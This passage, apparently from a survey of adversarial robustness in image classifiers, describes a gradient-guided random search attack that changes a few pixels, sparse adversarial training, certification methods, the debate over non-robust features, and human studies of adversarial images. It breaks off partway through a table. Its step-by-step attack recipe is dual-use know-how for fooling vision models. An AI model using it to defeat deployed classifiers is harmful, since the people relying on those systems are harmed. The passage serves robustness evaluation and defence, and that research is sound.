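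The researchers then measured how well the gradient predicts the effects of changes. They paused searches on 12 CIFAR-10 and five ImageNet networks, tried many possible changes, and compared the real effects with the predicted ones. The table covers the RobustBench networks, which were adversarially trained against small changes. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean none.

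| What the attacker needs to know | Nine CIFAR-10 networks | Four ImageNet networks |
|---|---|---|
| How much a new pixel will change the margin (correlation) | 0.10 to 0.28 | −0.05 to 0.04 |
| Which new pixels will help most (rank correlation) | 0.11 to 0.28 | 0.06 to 0.12 |
| Which changed pixels contribute least (rank correlation) | 0.07 to 0.44 | 0.63 to 0.65 |
| Which extreme colour suits a new pixel best (correct choices; chance is 12.5%) | 26% to 36% | 15% to 23% |

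The gradient was worst at predicting the size of an effect. On two of the ImageNet networks, it predicted that the top 0.1% of new pixels would each lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but they raised it by 0.02 to 0.05. The margin's response was also most nonlinear for the pixels with the largest derivatives. On the two networks trained against sparse attacks, even the gradient's ranking of pixels tended to be reversed.

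Choosing a colour is easier, since it takes only the signs of three derivatives at one pixel, while choosing a location means comparing sizes across thousands of pixels. The signs found the best of the eight extreme colours only about a third of the time on CIFAR-10, but new pixels with those colours improved the attack 1.3 to 3.0 times as often as pixels with random ones. The measurements led to five rules:

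1. Accept a change only if it lowers the true loss, whatever the gradient predicts.
2. Follow the gradient's ranking of new pixels loosely.
3. Follow its ranking of pixels to restore more closely.
4. Set a new pixel's colour from the signs of its derivatives, and spend no further steps on adjusting it.
5. Do not propose the same pixel twice until the search has accepted a change, because the gradient stays the same until then.

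The attack draws pixels at random with probabilities proportional to e^(z/T), where z is the number of standard deviations by which a pixel's score exceeds the average and T is a temperature. A lower temperature makes the draws follow the ranking more closely. The attack uses a temperature of 4 for adding pixels and 1 for restoring them. A pixel with a z of 4 is 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as an average pixel at a temperature of 4, and 55 times as likely at a temperature of 1.

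The resulting attack, Gradient-guided Random Search, runs as follows:

1. Change k random pixels to random colours, and compute the loss and its gradient.
2. Score each unchanged pixel by how far the gradient predicts the loss would fall if it took its best colour. Score each changed pixel by how much it currently contributes.
3. Draw a few unchanged pixels to add and the same number of changed pixels to restore, leaving out any that the search has tried since it last accepted a change. This number starts at 80% of k and shrinks as the search goes on.
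4. Set each channel of a new pixel to 1 if raising it should lower the loss, and to 0 otherwise.
5. Run the network on the new image. Keep the swap if the loss has fallen, and undo it if not.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the network makes a mistake or the search reaches 10,000 steps.

The next table compares the robust accuracy that this attack and sparse-AutoAttack leave. A lower figure means a stronger attack.

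| Network | Pixels changed | Sparse-AutoAttack | Gradient-guided Random Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 5 | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, nine robust networks from RobustBench | 20 | 4.7% to 13.7% | 3.1% to 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10, two networks trained against sparse attacks | 20 | 35.2% and 61.3% | 34.8% and 58.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 50 | 2.6% | 3.3% |
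| ImageNet, four robust networks from RobustBench | 50 | 4.2% to 28.4% | 4.0% to 26.4% |

Twenty pixels are about 2% of a CIFAR-10 picture, and 50 are 0.1% of an ImageNet picture. The single search roughly matched or beat the three attacks together in nearly every test, and it was 3.7 to 5.0 times faster than running all three in full. It was clearly weaker on one CIFAR-10 network, leaving a robust accuracy of 6.4%, compared with 4.7% for sparse-AutoAttack. Each method also succeeded on some images where the other failed, so all these accuracy figures are upper bounds on true robustness.

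Older attacks did much worse with the same number of pixels. On the nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, σ-zero left 19% to 37% of images correctly classified, and PGD0 left 15% to 30%. The comparison is a little unfair to σ-zero, which counts changed colour values rather than pixels and has no fixed limit. On two of the ImageNet networks, σ-zero matched the new search.

Adversarial training against small changes gives some protection against changes to only a few pixels. In tests where an earlier version of the search changed five pixels, two of the RobustBench networks kept 45.2% and 59.6% accuracy, while the ordinary network kept about 6%. With 30 pixels, both RobustBench networks fell to about 0.5%.

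The 2026 tests did not include the original Jacobian-based attack, but they did test its design choices. That attack always changes the top-ranked pair of pixels, never checks whether the change helped, and never restores a pixel. When Gradient-guided Random Search accepted every change without checking, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 11.5 to 29.2 points higher. On two ImageNet networks, robust accuracy was 13.0% and 11.0% when the search followed the ranking of new pixels closely, at a temperature of 1, compared with 7.4% and 7.8% at a temperature of 4. GreedyPixel, a 2025 attack that sets the order of pixels once, from the derivatives at the original image, left the nine robust CIFAR-10 networks with 48% to 69% robust accuracy.

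The derivatives still helped the search. In tests on five CIFAR-10 networks, robust accuracy was 0.5 to 1.3 points higher when the search chose pixels at random instead of using the derivatives, and 0.9 to 2.5 points higher when it chose colours at random. Papernot and colleagues were therefore right that the Jacobian can help an attacker find useful pixels. But an attacker who relies on its predictions without checking them will miss many adversarial examples, and a defender who tests a network that way will overestimate its robustness.

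### Training against sparse attacks

The networks that kept 34.8% and 58.0% accuracy came from adversarial training with sparse projected gradient descent. The first used sAT, which trains on the altered images. The second used sTRADES, which also rewards the network for giving similar answers to the original and altered versions. Their accuracies on unaltered images were 84.5% and 89.8%, respectively.

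Adding a fixed set of adversarial examples to the training data, as Papernot and colleagues did in 2016, is a much weaker defense. In the paper that introduced Taylor JSMA, adding 20,000 such examples to the MNIST training data lowered the attack's success rate only from 98.68% to between 85% and 92%.

Training with sparse projected gradient descent is slow because it runs 20 attack steps on every batch of images. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, tried a single step, and sAT's robust accuracy against 20-pixel attacks fell from 36.2% to 0.0% because the one-step attack chose the wrong pixels. One-step training can also fail when the limit is on the size of the changes, but in that case the attack changes pixels by the wrong amount. When Zhong and colleagues scaled the one-step perturbations to various strengths, one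 network's accuracy never fell below 69.1%, but Sparse-AutoAttack, which could pick other pixels, reduced it to zero.

They also found that the training loss was unusually uneven. After a small change to the weights, a completely different set of pixels can become the worst case, so the loss jumps. Even when the attacker could change only one pixel, the loss was more uneven than with the other measures of perturbation size.

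Zhong and colleagues smoothed the loss by training on probabilities instead of all-or-nothing labels, and by including the loss on unaltered images. When they also added random noise to the training images, one-step training reached 63.0% robust accuracy in 50 minutes. The best 20-step version reached 65.5% in 5 hours and 22 minutes. Both networks had about 82% clean accuracy, well below the 89.8% of plain sTRADES. The robust accuracy figures come from sparse-AutoAttack, so a stronger attack might lower them.

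### Proofs for a handful of pixels

Randomised ablation can certify a classifier against every attack that changes up to a given number of pixels. Like randomised smoothing, it takes a vote over many copies of the image, but each copy shows only a small random selection of pixels. An attacker can therefore influence only the votes from copies that show an altered pixel.

For example, suppose each copy shows 40 of an MNIST image's 784 pixels and the attacker changes five. About 23% of the copies will show at least one altered pixel. If the winning class has more than 73% of the votes, the attacker cannot reduce its share to half. Deng and colleagues describe such certificates as strong but note that the extra work makes classification considerably slower.

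Proving that an ordinary network is safe without changing how it classifies is harder. Verification programs usually replace the network with a linear lower bound on its margin and look for the permitted change that lowers this bound the most. Suppose the bound is 9 for the original image, and changing each of four pixels could lower it by at most 5, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. An attacker who can change two pixels can lower it by at most 5 + 3 = 8, so the margin stays at 1 or more and the proof succeeds.

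Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks*, proved that the smallest convex region containing all the permitted images gives exactly this answer. A simpler region, shaped like an L1 limit, has almost the same volume but allows a fall of 2 × 5, so the same proof would fail. The exact calculation made the leading verification program 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest tests.

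If the bound is too loose to settle the question, Deng and colleagues split the possible attacks into smaller groups. They either fix one pixel as changed or divide the pixels into overlapping sets that together include every combination. If a group remains undecided after all possible splits, an exact solver searches it for an adversarial example.

They tested 13 small networks, leaving out images that attacks had already broken. The program proved 99.8% of the remaining cases safe against three changed pixels and 86.6% safe against five. For one MNIST network trained against sparse attacks, it proved 90 of 100 images safe at three pixels, and attacks had broken the other ten. At five pixels, it proved 52 safe, attacks had broken 43, and five remained undecided.

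On the largest network, with 34,688 units, Deng and colleagues tested only changes to three pixels. The program verified eight of nine images, averaging 13 minutes each. On a small CIFAR-10 network, it verified four of five images. The proofs therefore cover changes to three to six pixels on small networks, far fewer than the 20 pixels changed in attacks on the leading robust networks.

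## Why adversarial examples exist: the dispute over features, 2018 to 2026

Attacks and proofs can show whether a network fails on altered images, but not why. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues attributed these failures to networks being too linear. From 2018 researchers looked for explanations in the geometry of high-dimensional space and the patterns in the training images. The cause matters for designing defences. Better training might remove adversarial examples if they are accidental flaws, but if they exploit patterns that do predict the class, a network can become robust only by giving up some of the information it now uses.

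### Small error rates in many dimensions

Justin Gilmer and colleagues made the geometric argument in *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), using a task simple enough to analyse exactly. The data lie on two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to decide which sphere a point is on. Checking whether a point's distance from the centre exceeds 1.15 classifies every point correctly. Neural networks made very few errors on this task but were extremely hard to make robust.

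The explanation rests on the isoperimetric inequality, which *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) applies to the same data. Suppose a network misclassifies 0.1% of the inner sphere, and those errors form a single round cap. In 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, half of the sphere would lie within about 0.056 of the cap, because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface is close to any equator. Any other arrangement of the errors would put at least as many points that close. Cutting the error rate to one in a million raises the distance only to about 0.086, while the perfect rule withstands changes of up to 0.15.

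This argument assumes that the classifier makes some errors and that the data spread evenly over a high-dimensional surface. It doesn't apply to the perfect rule, which makes no errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) also describes a method that learns a nearly perfect robust classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data. The method uses the fact that two random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost always about √2 times the radius apart, which is 1.41 on the inner sphere and 1.84 on the outer one. If it links every pair of points closer than a threshold slightly above 1.41, the inner points form one large group and the outer points stay isolated. Robust classification of the spheres is therefore possible, even though ordinary networks rarely achieve it.

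Ali Shafahi and colleagues showed in the same year that adversarial examples are inevitable for some kinds of data, because every possible class boundary passes close to a large share of the inputs. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) accepted that the same might be true of real images. But they argued that this could not fully explain adversarial examples in practice, since researchers had already trained reasonably robust networks on standard datasets.

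Photographs also do not spread evenly over the space of possible images. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated that the photographs in one CIFAR-10 class vary in only about 10 to 20 dimensions. On a sphere in 20 dimensions, an error rate of 0.1% guarantees only that half the points are within about 0.67 of an error, twelve times as far as in 3,072 dimensions. The argument then gives little reason to expect that small perturbations will cause errors.

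Human vision is another reason to doubt that adversarial examples are inevitable. People also misclassify some photographs, so if geometry alone forced errors to lie close to nearly every image, tiny changes should fool people too. However, the perturbations that fool networks mostly do not fool people. This evidence is not conclusive, because nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system and search for the changes that would fool it best. It does show that a system can recognise objects well and withstand the particular changes that fool networks.

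### Features that predict the class but break easily

Ilyas and colleagues proposed that networks are vulnerable because they learn patterns in standard datasets that people cannot see but that predict the class of new images. Training a network only for accuracy does not favor visible features, such as an ear, over invisible patterns that predict equally well.

Their definitions cover two classes, with labels y of +1 and −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. It is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

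average of y × f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to every image:

average of [smallest value of y × f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above 0

A useful, non-robust feature agrees with the label on average, but an attacker can destroy or reverse that agreement. Suppose one feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can shift it by 0.1. Its agreement falls from 1 to 0.9, so it is robust. Another feature has an average agreement of 0.3, but the attacker can shift it by 0.5. Its agreement falls to −0.2, so on average it points to the wrong class.

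A simplified case shows how a good feature can be so fragile. Each input has two numbers, and each class follows a Gaussian distribution. The numbers average 1 and 0.1 in class A, and −1 and −0.1 in class B. Within each class, the first number has a standard deviation of 1 and the second has a standard deviation of 0.05. The second number differs less between the classes but is far more consistent, so the most accurate classifier gives it 40 times as much weight. That classifier is right 98.7% of the time, but an attacker who can shift the second number by 0.2 reduces its accuracy to about 9%. A classifier that uses only the first number is right 84% of the time, and a shift of 0.2 in that number reduces its accuracy by only about five percentage points.

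Ilyas and colleagues proved that in the Gaussian setting, vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the attacker's measure of change and one based on how much the data normally vary. If an input number is usually steady, a shift in it can be small by the first measure but large by the second. Adversarial training makes the classifier treat steady numbers as noisier than they are, so it relies on them less.

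### Removing non-robust features from the training images

To test the idea on real images, Ilyas and colleagues first tried to build a training set without non-robust features. They took an adversarially trained network and assumed that the values in its second-to-last layer measured mostly robust features. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they started from a different, randomly chosen image and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps so that it produced nearly the same values in that layer. They gave the new image the label of the training image it was made to match. Any other pattern in the new image came from the random starting image, so it had no connection with the label.

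They then trained a new network on these "robustified" images without adversarial examples. For comparison, they built another dataset by the same method, using an ordinary network instead of the robust one. The table shows accuracy on the original test images.

| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 limit 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
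| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, images matched to an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robustified images produced substantial robustness, so the training method cannot be the only cause of the problem. The result also held when the new network's architecture differed from that of the network used to build the dataset, which means the images did not simply encode the old network's weights.

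This experiment does not show that the missing patterns were useful, though. Matching a robust network may have removed misleading quirks that would not have helped classify new images.

### Learning from images with the wrong labels

The other experiment tested usefulness directly, by training a network on images in which only the perturbations matched the labels:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
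2. For each training image, choose a wrong class and use projected gradient descent to make the network assign the image to that class. The L2 size of the change is at most 0.5 for CIFAR-10.
3. Label the altered image with the wrong class.
4. Train a new network on these images and labels.
5. Test the new network on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

Every image in the new training set looks mislabeled to a person, yet the new network did much better than chance on real photographs. If the perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first network, learning them would not have helped. ImageNet here means a reduced version with nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects.

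| Training labels | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, each class shifted to the next | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The version with shifted labels gives the strongest evidence, even though its accuracy is lower. In that version, every cat is perturbed towards "deer" and labelled "deer". A network that relied on the visible features would learn this consistent but wrong rule, label an ordinary cat "deer", and score close to zero on the test. Only 16.2% of the network's answers followed that rule, and its 43.7% accuracy must come from something in the perturbations that also identifies deer in unaltered photographs.

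Ilyas and colleagues repeated the test with perturbations made against an adversarially trained network, which should contain few non-robust features. The new network followed the shifted rule on 65.5% of test images and gave the correct label on only 5.8%. They also checked the original result on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test images. The network trained on shifted labels scored 44% there, so its success was not limited to one well-used test set.

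Non-robust features would also explain transfer. Two networks trained on similar images should learn many of the same features, so a perturbation that reverses those features should fool both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the images with shifted labels. The architectures that learned most from the perturbations were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed transfer to networks learning similar weights, and this result suggests that those weights might encode the same non-robust features.

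### The replies of 2019

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published several replies, most with new experiments. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) tested whether the perturbations might also contain faint robust features. Goh took ten simple features from a robust linear classifier and trained a new linear classifier on those features alone. With random labels, it scored 23.5% on CIFAR-10, well above the 10% expected from guessing, so robust features had evidently leaked into that dataset. With shifted labels, it scored 6.81%, so Goh found no leakage there and thought it plausible that non-robust features explained most of the accuracy.

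Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* identified a different weakness in the definitions. It considers the sum of a robust feature, which is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and noise that is unrelated to the class but that an attacker can shift by 3. The sum still predicts the class on average, and the attacker can reverse its sign, so it counts as useful and non-robust even though it is only a robust feature plus noise. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted this but pointed out that it could not explain their results. An attack on such a feature would change only the noise, so a network trained on the shifted labels would connect the robust part with the wrong class and fail on the test.

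Wallace (2019) argued in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that the experiments were a special case of learning from a model's errors. He trained a network on unaltered images that all had wrong labels, and it still classified the original test images with some success. Engstrom and colleagues explained how this can happen. A mediocre model that connects green backgrounds with frogs may label a horse in a field "frog". A new network trained on that mistake learns to connect green with frogs, which is often right. They saw this as support for their view, because the new network could classify real images only if the old one's mistakes came from informative features.

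Preetum Nakkiran's reply had the greatest effect on the debate. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for adversarial examples that contain no useful features. Ordinary projected gradient descent is likely to add some. If it is turning a dog into a plane, it may make the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. To avoid this, Nakkiran trained ten more networks on the same task and minimised:

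(attacked network's loss for the wrong class) + (average loss of the ten other networks for the correct class)

The first term fools one network, while the second keeps the others correct. The table compares these examples with ordinary ones under an L-infinity limit of 8/255 and an L2 limit of 2.5. The last two columns show results for a new network trained on the altered images with shifted labels.

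| Attack | Fooled the attacked network | Fooled a newly trained network | Test answers matching the true labels | Test answers matching the shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His examples almost always fooled the attacked network but rarely fooled another, and a network trained on them learned nothing useful from the perturbations. The same network therefore has both kinds of adversarial example within the same limits, and a standard attack tends to find the kind that contains features.

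Nakkiran also built a dataset in which non-robust features could not be the cause of adversarial examples. Its images are entirely black or entirely white, with a little noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels are wrong. If black is −1 and white is +1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. Nakkiran trained a deep network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. A change of 0.01 was then enough to alter its classification of almost every test image. The network had still been robust after one pass through the data. To fit the wrong labels, it had to classify nearly identical images differently, which made it fragile.

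Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They argued that fixing the accidental flaws would not be enough, because an attacker could still exploit the useful features. They also noted that Nakkiran's examples did not transfer and that a new network learned nothing from them, which strengthened the case for a link between transfer and features.

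This answer holds up for the main claim, but it is narrower than their paper's title suggests. Engstrom and colleagues also argued that networks trained on the shifted labels learned more from the non-robust features than from the robust ones. That was true in their experiment, but when Nakkiran repeated it with an ordinary L-infinity attack, the shifted rule, which relies on the robust features, won by 40.4% to 23.7%. Whether a network learns more from robust or non-robust features in this test therefore depends on how the attacker made the perturbations.

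### Telling the two kinds apart

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, developed a way to sort individual adversarial examples. They train four more networks with the same design as the attacked one but different random starting weights, and average the probabilities the four give. They then compute:

score = (change in the average output caused by the perturbation) / (typical difference in output between real images of the two classes)

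Crawford and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon distance to measure how much an attack changes other networks' output probabilities. The distance is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. A score near 1 means that the other networks give the altered image almost entirely different probabilities, so the attack has probably changed features they all use. When the score is near 0, the probabilities barely change, and the researchers call the example an adversarial bug.

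The table shows the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 with a score below 0.05. The tests covered an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one, and one trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that looks for weights where the loss stays low after small changes to them.

| L-infinity limit | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware minimisation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
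| 1/255 | 51.4% | 9.2% | – |
| 3/255 | 32.3% | 8.0% | – |
| 5/255 | 10.4% | 1.8% | 29.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 26.1% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 18.1% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 2.3% |

On the ordinary network, about half of the successful attacks at the smallest limit were bugs, and almost none were at 8/255. A standard attack changes shared features once the limit is large enough to allow it. Bugs still exist at 8/255, where Nakkiran had found plenty by looking for them. Adversarial training raised the amount of change needed for both kinds of attack.

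Sharpness-aware minimisation mainly protected against bugs. Changing the shared features took an average L-infinity perturbation of about 0.013, the same as for the ordinary network. After adversarial training, it took 0.051. This result counts against researchers' earlier suggestion that sharpness-aware minimisation makes networks learn more robust features.

A weakness of the score is that it defines features by transfer, so if networks of one design share a flaw that has nothing to do with the data, it counts that flaw as a feature. But Crawford and colleagues found separate evidence for the distinction. They randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured adversarial examples, as they had done with the training images. Of the ordinary adversarial examples, 95.1% kept the wrong label the attacker had chosen. Of those made by Nakkiran's method, only 3.9% did, and 85.7% went back to the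 correct label. They accept that there is probably no sharp boundary between the two kinds, so any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary.

Crawford and colleagues then re-examined the 2019 robustified dataset. A network trained on their version of it kept 42.2% accuracy at a limit of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, while the adversarially trained network kept 83.2% and 61.6%. At 8/255, only 6.4% of the successful attacks scored below 0.05, too few for adversarial bugs to explain the difference. Most of the attacks changed shared features, so the new network had learned non-robust features from images that were supposed to contain none. The 2019 experiment had made these features less useful but had not removed them.

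### Medical images and ordinary photographs

If non-robust features come from the data, they should appear in more than photographs of animals and vehicles. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues repeated the wrong-label experiment on five collections of medical images, including X-rays, ultrasound and tissue slides (*Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, 2026). Networks that learned only from the perturbations beat chance on all five. Their accuracy, averaged equally over the classes, was 59.24% on tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing would give 50%. However, the researchers chose the wrong labels at random, as in the version of the experiment where Goh had found leakage, so robust features may account for some of this accuracy.

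They also compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, both on clean test images and on images spoiled by blur, noise or altered contrast.

| Images | Ordinary, clean | Adversarially trained, clean | Ordinary, spoiled | Adversarially trained, spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 88.55% | 76.08% | 24.89% | 45.78% |
| Retinal scans | 82.90% | 72.60% | 27.72% | 60.90% |

The ordinary networks were more accurate than the adversarially trained ones when the test images resembled the training images, but much less accurate when they did not. An ordinary network could therefore become less accurate when a hospital changes its scanner, even without an attacker. Pneumonia X-rays were an exception, where adversarial training did not help with damaged images. Mouton and colleagues tested small images and artificial damage, and they did not train the ordinary networks on damaged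 images, which might have narrowed the gap.

Non-robust features may also cause mistakes on unaltered images. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, ran an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. The ordinary network correctly classified 5,002 photographs that the adversarially trained network got wrong, as expected from its higher accuracy, but it also misclassified 2,140 (4.28% of the total) that the adversarially trained network got right. Zhang and colleagues argued that non-robust features had led the ordinary network to the wrong class on these 2,140 photographs.

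They tested this by removing fine detail. With a moderate filter, the ordinary network correctly classified 31.8% of the 2,140 photographs it had previously got wrong. On the photographs that only the ordinary network had got right, a stronger filter reduced its accuracy from 100% to 23.7%. Fine detail had evidently hurt accuracy on the first group and helped on the second. But the detail was not harmful in itself, because when the researchers transplanted it from the misclassified photographs onto photographs that both networks had classified correctly, it caused the same mistake only 0.17% of the time.

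Trimming 2% from the edges removed 738 of the 2,140 photographs from the group but added 873 others. The mistakes therefore depend on how details line up within each picture, and small adjustments mostly replace one set of mistakes with another.

Some of this would happen even without non-robust features. Any two networks disagree on some images. Zhang and colleagues also selected these photographs because the ordinary network had misclassified them, so a filter could only improve its score on them, and even a meaningless change will correct some borderline errors. More than two-thirds of the photographs stayed misclassified after filtering. The results fit the idea that useful features sometimes mislead, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence from the shifted-label experiment that the features are useful.

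It is also unclear whether these patterns are properties of the data alone. According to Zhang and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argued that non-robust features are shortcuts that help networks trained on labels but not networks trained by other methods. If so, a feature can be predictive and still depend on how the network learned. Engstrom and colleagues had allowed for this possibility in 2019 when they said that some architectures might never learn such features.

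### The set of all images a network calls a cat

Salvatore and colleagues studied how much of the space of possible images a network assigns to each class, rather than what a perturbation changes, which is the focus of research on features. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs, with every value between 0 and 1, that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9. For "cat", this includes photographs of cats and anything else the network confidently labels a cat.

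Nobody can list such a set, so they sampled from it. Each sample starts as random noise. The algorithm follows the gradient to raise the class probability, moves any value outside the valid range back inside it, and stops when the probability passes 0.9. For an ordinary network, the result still looks like noise.

They measured the dimension of the samples with the participation ratio. The method finds the independent directions in which the samples vary and the variance λ along each one, then computes:

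participation ratio = (sum of all λ)² / (sum of all λ²)

If three directions have equal variances, the ratio is 3. If the variances are 10, 1 and 1, the ratio is 144/102, or about 1.4, because most of the variation is in one direction.

The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but only about 10 for the photographs in a single class. On ImageNet, it was over 130,000 out of 150,528 for an ordinary network, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text, gave similar results, even when the text was a meaningless string of letters.

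A set that extends in nearly every direction comes close to nearly every image. Two random values between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6, so if a set extends in d of the D directions, its squared distance from a random image is about (D − d)/6. For a CIFAR-10 image, where D is 3,072, the squared distance is about 510 when d is 10 and only 2 when d is 3,060. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples exist because every image is close to the "cat" set, and that no network will be truly robust until its sets have about as few dimensions as people's.

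If this is right, more robust networks should have sets with fewer dimensions. The researchers tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%, and the dimension fell as robustness rose, although nobody had trained the networks for this. The most robust ones still had a participation ratio of about 250. Samples from these networks were mostly unrecognisable, but in a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the classes with the lowest ratios (140 for horses, 133 for dogs and 80 for deer) produced some recognisable pictures.

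### What the dimensions can explain

The figures 3,060 and 10 are not directly comparable, because the first describes everything the network accepts as a cat and the second describes only a sample of photographs. People would also accept drawings, blurred pictures and photographs covered in speckles. If the pixel values in the photographs have a standard deviation of about 0.25, blending each photograph half and half with random noise raises the participation ratio from 10 to about 54, and many of the objects would probably still be recognisable. A fair figure for people is therefore likely to be several times 10, though still far below 3,060.

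The sampling method also affects the result. The search starts from random noise, which varies almost equally in all 3,072 directions, and stops as soon as the network is confident. With an ordinary network, the noise hardly has to change, so the samples keep nearly all of its variety. With a robust network, it has to change much more, which leaves less of that variety. A high participation ratio therefore partly reflects the fact that small changes can make the network classify any input as a cat, so it is not surprising that the ratio falls as robustness rises.

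The probability threshold may also exaggerate the difference between networks. Ordinary networks often give correctly classified photographs a probability of 95% or more, but robust ones typically give them only 60% to 70%. A threshold of 90% therefore shrinks a robust network's set by excluding many real photographs. The correlation across the 18 networks also does not show whether lower dimension causes robustness or adversarial training produces both.

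These objections do not affect the observation that an ordinary network confidently assigns vast numbers of meaningless images to every class. This explains why an attacker can reach any class from almost any starting point, but not why a network trained only on perturbations can classify real photographs. If "cat" merely filled most of the space, the nearest point labelled "cat" could lie in any direction, and the change needed to reach it would teach a new network nothing about cats. Explaining the 43.7% accuracy on shifted labels still requires something like the features that Ilyas and colleagues described.

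## Whether people see what the networks see, 2016 to 2026

Testing the claim that networks rely on patterns people cannot see requires experiments with human viewers. These experiments have found that some perturbations made to fool networks also push people's judgements in the same direction, but usually much less.

### The human study in the 2016 paper

To check that people could still read their altered digits, Papernot and colleagues recruited 349 participants through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each image, participants said whether it was a digit and, if so, which one.

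| Images | Recognised as a digit | Named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97.4% | 95.3% |
| Up to 14.29% of pixels changed | 95% | 90% |
| More than 14.29% of pixels changed | – | 71% |

People made about twice as many mistakes on the altered digits as on the originals, even when the attack changed fewer pixels than the threshold of 14.29%, or 112 pixels. They still read most of the altered digits correctly, while the network gave the attacker's chosen answer in 97% of attempts. In another test, people named digits about as well as the originals when the attack changed each pixel by no more than 0.7 instead of 1, though it must alter more pixels when each change is smaller.

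The paper also says that people "cannot perceive the perturbation", but the study did not test this, because nobody asked the participants whether an image looked altered.

Some later studies test whether people notice a change. In *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a background in machine learning compared altered photographs with the originals. They identified the altered one 4.2% of the time when the attack was designed to hide its patch, and 94.5% of the time with another patch attack. *SCOOTER* (2025) proposes a standard procedure in which people rate how likely an image is to have been modified. Neither measure shows whether people still recognise the object.

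The 2016 study also left open whether people's mistakes were related to the attack. For example, it does not report whether people who misread a 4 tended to see a 7 when the attack had made the network classify it as a 7.

### Guessing what the machine saw

Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people could guess a network's misreadings of 100 of the 2016 digits. They told participants that a machine had misread each digit and asked which of the other nine digits it had chosen. Overall, 89% of participants picked the network's answer more often than chance, and for 73% of the images, participants picked it more often than chance.

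This was one of eight experiments, most with about 200 participants. Several used "fooling images", which are abstract patterns or coloured static that a network confidently labels as an object. Unlike the usual adversarial examples, these images never showed anything recognisable. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition was a reliable guide to how machines classify such images.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected to how Zhou and Firestone had counted agreement. In one experiment, people chose from 48 labels for each of 48 images, so someone guessing at random would match the network about once. Anyone with two or more matches counted as agreeing with the network, as did half of those with exactly one. By this method, 45% of people guessing at random would have counted as agreeing. Zhou and Firestone reported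 that 88% and 90% of participants agreed with the network in two versions of the experiment, but none of the 335 participants matched it on even half of the images.

Dujmović and colleagues calculated the average share of images on which people and networks agreed:

| Images | Number of options | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, with the network's label and a random one | 2 | 74.2% | 50% |
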